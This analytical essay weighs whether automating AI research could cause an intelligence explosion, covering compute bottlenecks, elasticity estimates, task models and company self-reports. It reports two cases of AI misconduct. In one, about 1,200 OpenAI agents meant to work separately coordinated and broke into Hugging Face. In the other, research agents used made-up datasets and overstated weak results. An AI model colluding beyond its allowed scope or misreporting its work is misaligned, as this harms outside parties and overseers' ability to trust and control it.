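Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations of one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. A company that can easily replace researchers with chips should respond by buying many more chips per employee, so they estimated:

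log(computing per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of computing)

Each 1% rise in wages relative to computing prices was associated with about 2.58% more computing per employee. If that is right, a shortage of either computing or workers does little to hold back research.

Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so the computing power each experiment needs grows in proportion to those runs. Although chips got cheaper, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. After adding the size of training runs to the equation, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

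| Estimate of σ | Any computing counts | Only near-frontier experiments count |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the last row, the first version also falls below 1, which implies a ceiling, although a high one (more than 300 times today's pace with equal weights). Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in every check, which overstates how well this row matches the others.

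The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they used a 2024 press report about OpenAI to assume that it always equals a third of the computing used for training. That makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. They call the attempt to measure σ inconclusive.

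Better data from normal years might not show which elasticity is right, because very different elasticities predict nearly the same result for small changes. The table uses equal weights.

| Research work, with chips fixed | Pace if σ = 0.7 | Pace if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 32 | 330 |

This is a good reason to run experiments, as Ho and Whitfill propose. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and compare what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. But no manager could reliably tell 38% more progress from 47%, so a useful test has to change one input by a large factor. Companies can now do that by assigning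 AI workers to a project instead of hiring people.

### Do small experiments work?

Researchers need fewer chips if the improvements they find on small models also help large ones. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats whether improvements carry over in this way as a key point of dispute about an intelligence explosion.

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Anson Ho reviews in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computing to reach the same performance in training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, which the researchers treat as roughly the frontier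 of AI training in 2024–25, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times.

Most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Some of the measured progress in software may therefore have come from companies buying more chips, which made these two old discoveries more valuable. If the stock of chips were fixed, that source of progress would stop.

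Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 100, better algorithms help until A reaches 100 and then do nothing until the company gets more chips.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000 figure assumes the trend continues to runs a hundred thousand times larger. Ho also doubts that scale explains everything, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training computing. He thinks better training data more likely explains that improvement. AI companies may also have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company with a fixed stock of chips would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already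 do to some extent.

Data could also become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks of the answers. Learning more biology may require data from new experiments, which can take as long as cells need to grow.

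### Is a factory a good guide?

Forethought thinks the manufacturing estimates are weak evidence about AI research. A washing machine manufacturer can't learn much by making miniature washing machines, but AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and think harder about which to run. Economists also usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. Estimates over longer periods tend to be nearer to 1, possibly because firms eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast AI researchers might do this in weeks.

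The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers rather than better ones. Forethought cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. Their median guess was six times, which is above the fivefold ceiling. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they fit the common view that good researchers waste fewer experiments.

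A more fundamental objection is that the number of experiments can grow even if the supply of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips. Experiments and researchers then both increase, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, whatever the elasticity.

This works only if companies can keep learning from models of a given ability while their best models improve. If each experiment must be nearly as large as the latest training run, more efficient software improves both by the same factor, and the number of experiments stays the same. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen sharply, yet software kept improving. That counts against an elasticity near zero,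 but the evidence is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because larger training runs may have produced some of the progress that seemed to come from research.

Forethought estimates that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which with equal weights would allow progress to become at least 32 times as fast. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that, in less than a year, software improvements alone could have the same effect as 100,000 times as much computing power for training. That range is a judgement, and at its lower end Erdil and Barnett could well be right. Even at σ = 0.7 with equal weights, a company with a thousand times as much research work would at first make a year's progress in under three months.

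### More and better chips

The ceiling rises in proportion to the stock of chips. If that stock keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, a ceiling of five times today's pace would rise to about 17 times after one year and 54 times after two. Meanwhile, ideas would get harder to find. If r is 1, the two effects cancel in the long run and software improves as fast as the stock of chips grows, which is close to its current rate of improvement. Abundant AI researchers would then bring a burst of progress, but lasting acceleration would require the stock of chips to grow faster.

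AI could help by designing better chips. A chip that does twice as much work allows twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, so both inputs grow together. But this loop is slower than the software loop, because factories have to make the new chips. Erdil and Barnett think AI could speed this up only if companies used it throughout the chip supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply it. On their view, getting past the bottleneck would therefore depend on broad automation, including ordinary work at chipmakers, power companies and building sites.

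Money and politics also limit the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that spending on computing can't grow faster than the economy forever, and that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Tasks that stay slow

Chips are only one possible bottleneck. Tasks that only people can do could also hold research back, and Tadepalli's task model gives a ceiling for that case:

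maximum research output = human output × (1 − a)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here a is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how easily one task replaces another. Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61. If AI does half the tasks at no cost and people concentrate on the rest, research output rises at most sixfold. If AI does 90% of them, output could rise up to about 370-fold. This limit can therefore rise very fast as AI takes over the last few tasks.

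AI may also run out of good ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. The agents' results come from a single run, so another run might look quite different.

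Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. They call slow tasks "weak links" because these tasks limit total output even if the output of every other task is unlimited. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the person. They estimate that machines improve 5 percentage points a year faster than people, so a machine that starts level with a person is about 2.7 times as productive as that person after 20 years.

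Jones and Tonetti then project this process forward, with machines gradually taking over research tasks as well as production. In their simulation, growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more. But output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at constant growth, and 19% higher in 2060. That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year in the first 20 years of the simulation and 0.7 in the next 20.

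They try three assumptions about the distant future. If machines eventually do everything, income becomes infinite at a finite date. If people always keep a few tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people's own productivity on those tasks improves. In the third case, capital's share of income stays constant. Output per person looks much the same in all three cases for the first 75 years, so whether AI will ever do the last few tasks hardly affects the forecast for this century.

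The projected gain in output depends heavily on the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti base their projection on decades in which machines took over tasks slowly, and their estimates of that history are very provisional. Automation is now much faster inside AI companies. By Anthropic's own measure, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If AI took over tasks in the rest of the economy at a similar speed, output in 2040 could be far more than 4% above its old path.

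## Will AI automate research before ordinary work?

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to replace a large part of the general workforce before it can fully take over research. A scientist has to handle equipment, work with other people and keep a project on course for months, so an AI that could do the whole job could already do most other jobs.

### The task lists

Erdil and Barnett's main example is the medical scientist. O*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations, lists 14 tasks for this job and rates the importance of each. They guessed that AI could do six of them using only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic, mathematics or code. These include writing articles and applying for grants. The other eight include preparing tissue samples, using electron microscopes and planning studies of disease. The six make up 43% of the tasks, or 40% when weighted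 by importance, but include only one of the five most important.

Some of these labels could easily be reversed. Erdil and Barnett think planning and directing a study takes more than reasoning, though much of the planning happens at a desk. They think conferring with health departments takes only reasoning, though they also list coordinating with other people among the hard parts of research.

They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex computer use, and those that need someone to be physically present. They conclude that much of research involves physical work or long stretches of independent work. But the model worked from one-line descriptions, which can't show how scientists spend their days, and a count of tasks doesn't measure how much faster research would go if AI did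 half of them.

O*NET is least useful for AI research. A later newsletter post from Epoch AI points out that the first task listed for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do. The post proposes its own list of more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI already automates each. It describes the ratings as quite subjective and warns that AI might make some tasks unnecessary, since AI researchers may not need to write each other memos.

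The medical scientist's job shows why AI can't soon take over biology, but it is a poor guide to AI research, which happens almost entirely on computers.

### Why AI research could come early

A published reply to the essay argues that AI research may be automated early, even compared with other jobs that people can do remotely. If the first AI workers are expensive to run, companies will use them where human workers cost the most, and AI researchers earn very high salaries. Failures matter less in research, where one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, than in surgery, where every operation has to go right. Few regulations require a person to do AI research. AI companies also know the work well and have years of their own code to train models on.

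Chan and colleagues also think AI research may well be automated before most other work. They add that many of its results are easy to measure, and that automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors.

OpenAI's spending fits the argument about salaries. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026. These agents carry out multi-step work on a computer by themselves. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. Both figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs may well be lower, but few employers would pay anything like that to help an ordinary office worker.

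The argument about failure is only partly right, because trying many ideas helps only if someone can tell which of them worked. That is easy when the goal is a faster program but hard when the question is open-ended. Most of the reply's other points also apply to commercial programming, which is ordinary work by Erdil and Barnett's standards. Those points are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated before nursing, but weaker reasons to expect it to be automated before other software work.

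AI companies may be the first to benefit, even if AI learns to do many jobs at about the same time. They can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, while a hospital has to buy it, test it and reorganise around it.

### Economic value and national power

The reply also argues that research could matter more for national power than for output. A country that automated research in AI, chip design, cyber operations and weapons might grow less than one that automated work throughout its economy, but still gain more power. Competition between countries would then push governments to automate strategic research first.

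This is consistent with Erdil and Barnett, who rank the uses of AI by their economic and social value. A new way to break into a rival's computer networks might add nothing to GDP. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might act pre-emptively.

The point is most convincing for cyber operations, which need little besides computers. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on cyber tests coordinated with each other and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. So AI had dangerous cyber skills well before it had any clear effect on national output. A better missile still needs factories and suppliers, so broad automation would matter for military power too. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments and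 supply chains remained slow.

### What AI companies report about themselves

The table shows figures that AI companies have published on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues cite two of the Anthropic figures, and the figure for code per engineer comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Self-reported measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code that AI wrote | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
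| Anthropic: code per engineer per quarter | 1 (average for 2021–25) | 8 times as much, 2026 |
| Anthropic: share of R&D that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23%, March 2026 | 46%, October 2026 |
| OpenAI: success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13%, March 2026 | 35%, October 2026 |

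The first two rows measure code, which is easy to count but may not lead to better AI. OpenAI cautioned that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more research progress (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*). The share of R&D that AI completes is a more relevant measure, but Anthropic has to judge what counts as a piece of research and how much supervision is "high-level".

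In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The claim is believable if it means the system sometimes completes multi-day tasks, but a company couldn't leave it to work alone for days.

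Success also varies widely by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some programming is still harder for agents than writing up results, even though AI writes most of the code at Anthropic.

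Because success rates differ by task, the average depends on which tasks researchers delegate. At OpenAI's success rates, an agent given equal numbers of monitoring tasks and tasks that involve code for running models would complete 52% of them. If three quarters of the tasks were monitoring, the same agent would complete about 66%. OpenAI acknowledged that part of its reported improvement may reflect changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

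Infobae also reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These recollections might understate the software's role, but they suggest that AI contributed much more to carrying out research than to deciding what to try.

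### Outside checks

The case for early automation assumes that much of AI research is software engineering, an assumption that Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* states openly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional computing power for experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade a conference submission.

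The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, many of them made up or selected by hand, and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

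Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written them and may have preferred their own methods. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The result is still better evidence about open-ended research than a count of lines of code.

Anonymous peer review would avoid some of the bias, but it is unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results imply that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. A company could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that got in.

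Kirgis and colleagues write in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that even a hundredfold speedup in engineering would make research as a whole only slightly faster if the remaining work stays hard to automate.

In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. The pattern so far is close to what researchers expected two years earlier, when they said in interviews for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

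METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to estimate AI's effect on the whole company. In November 2026 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speedup probably came from people using AI as an assistant.

Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal polls, employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

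METR's estimate has weaknesses too. It relies on tests of tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

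### Ordinary work so far

AI has had no comparably clear effect on the wider economy. The economist Chad Syverson reviewed the American data for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, in August 2026. Labour productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster growth lasted for a decade, GDP per person would be about 7% higher than otherwise.

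Syverson doubts that AI started this acceleration, because investment in AI was still small at the time. Americans had also started more businesses and changed jobs more often as the pandemic eased. AI may be contributing now, since both investment and adoption have grown quickly.

Companies in information, finance and professional services use AI the most, while those in mining, construction, hotels and restaurants use it the least. This pattern fits Erdil and Barnett's view that physical work is harder to automate. It also shows that AI is spreading through ordinary office work at the same time as it enters research. However, adoption figures count the companies that use AI, not how much work it does.

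If AI were already raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the sectors that use AI most. Syverson finds a correlation in that direction, but it is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail weakens it most, because productivity growth there rose despite low use of AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson warns against relying on a result that depends on dropping a sector that doesn't fit the pattern.

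The statistics may also show a gain late. Suppose a company with 100 employees has five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The company sells about 5% less than it could have, and the accounts don't count the new design as output, so measured productivity falls. When the redesign pays off, measured productivity rises faster than true productivity, because the accounts don't count the design as an input either. Syverson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve. He and two colleagues found that with earlier technologies, the statistics could understate productivity for well over a decade.

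Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that official figures understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they miss value created by companies that design chips but don't manufacture them, mainly Nvidia. Correcting this would make the AI boom look larger, but the extra output would come from selling chips for AI rather than from using AI to do people's jobs.

### The predictions of March 2025

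Erdil and Barnett were right that research would demand more than reasoning. They named independent action and coherence over long projects as obstacles, and the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested failed in these ways. The agents lost track of their instructions, misjudged how much time and money they had, and stuck with approaches that weren't working. No AI company has shown that it can hand over a researcher's whole job to AI.

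Their expectation that automating parts of research would bring only marginal gains has held up less well. If METR is right, partial automation has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. The essay's argument about job tasks doesn't rule out such a speedup, because it is about when AI can do all of a researcher's work, and AI can speed up research long before then.

The essay also predicted that AI would improve mainly because companies used more computing power, and less because of research. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and estimates that about 80% of the acceleration comes from using AI. If the pace has doubled, the acceleration accounts for half of current progress, so using AI accounts for about 40%. More computing power could still account for much of the other 60%, so this prediction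 looks doubtful but hasn't clearly failed.

Erdil and Barnett expected waves of job losses before AI transformed growth or medicine. In the studies Syverson reviews, AI had very little effect on employment in its first couple of years. This is consistent with their prediction, because AI has not yet transformed growth or medicine.

Testing the claim that AI will earn most of its revenue outside research would require AI companies' revenue broken down by use. Even then, revenue would be a poor measure of value. No customer pays when OpenAI's researchers use the company's own agents, so one of the most intensive uses of AI in research brings in no revenue directly. Sales of coding tools would also be hard to classify, because a bank might use a tool to maintain its website while a laboratory uses the same one to train a better model.

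Productivity statistics can't show whether AI will automate research before ordinary work, because they count the gains from a better model in the industry that uses the model, not in the research that produced it. A fairer test would compare how long AI can work without human help on open-ended research and on ordinary office projects of similar length.
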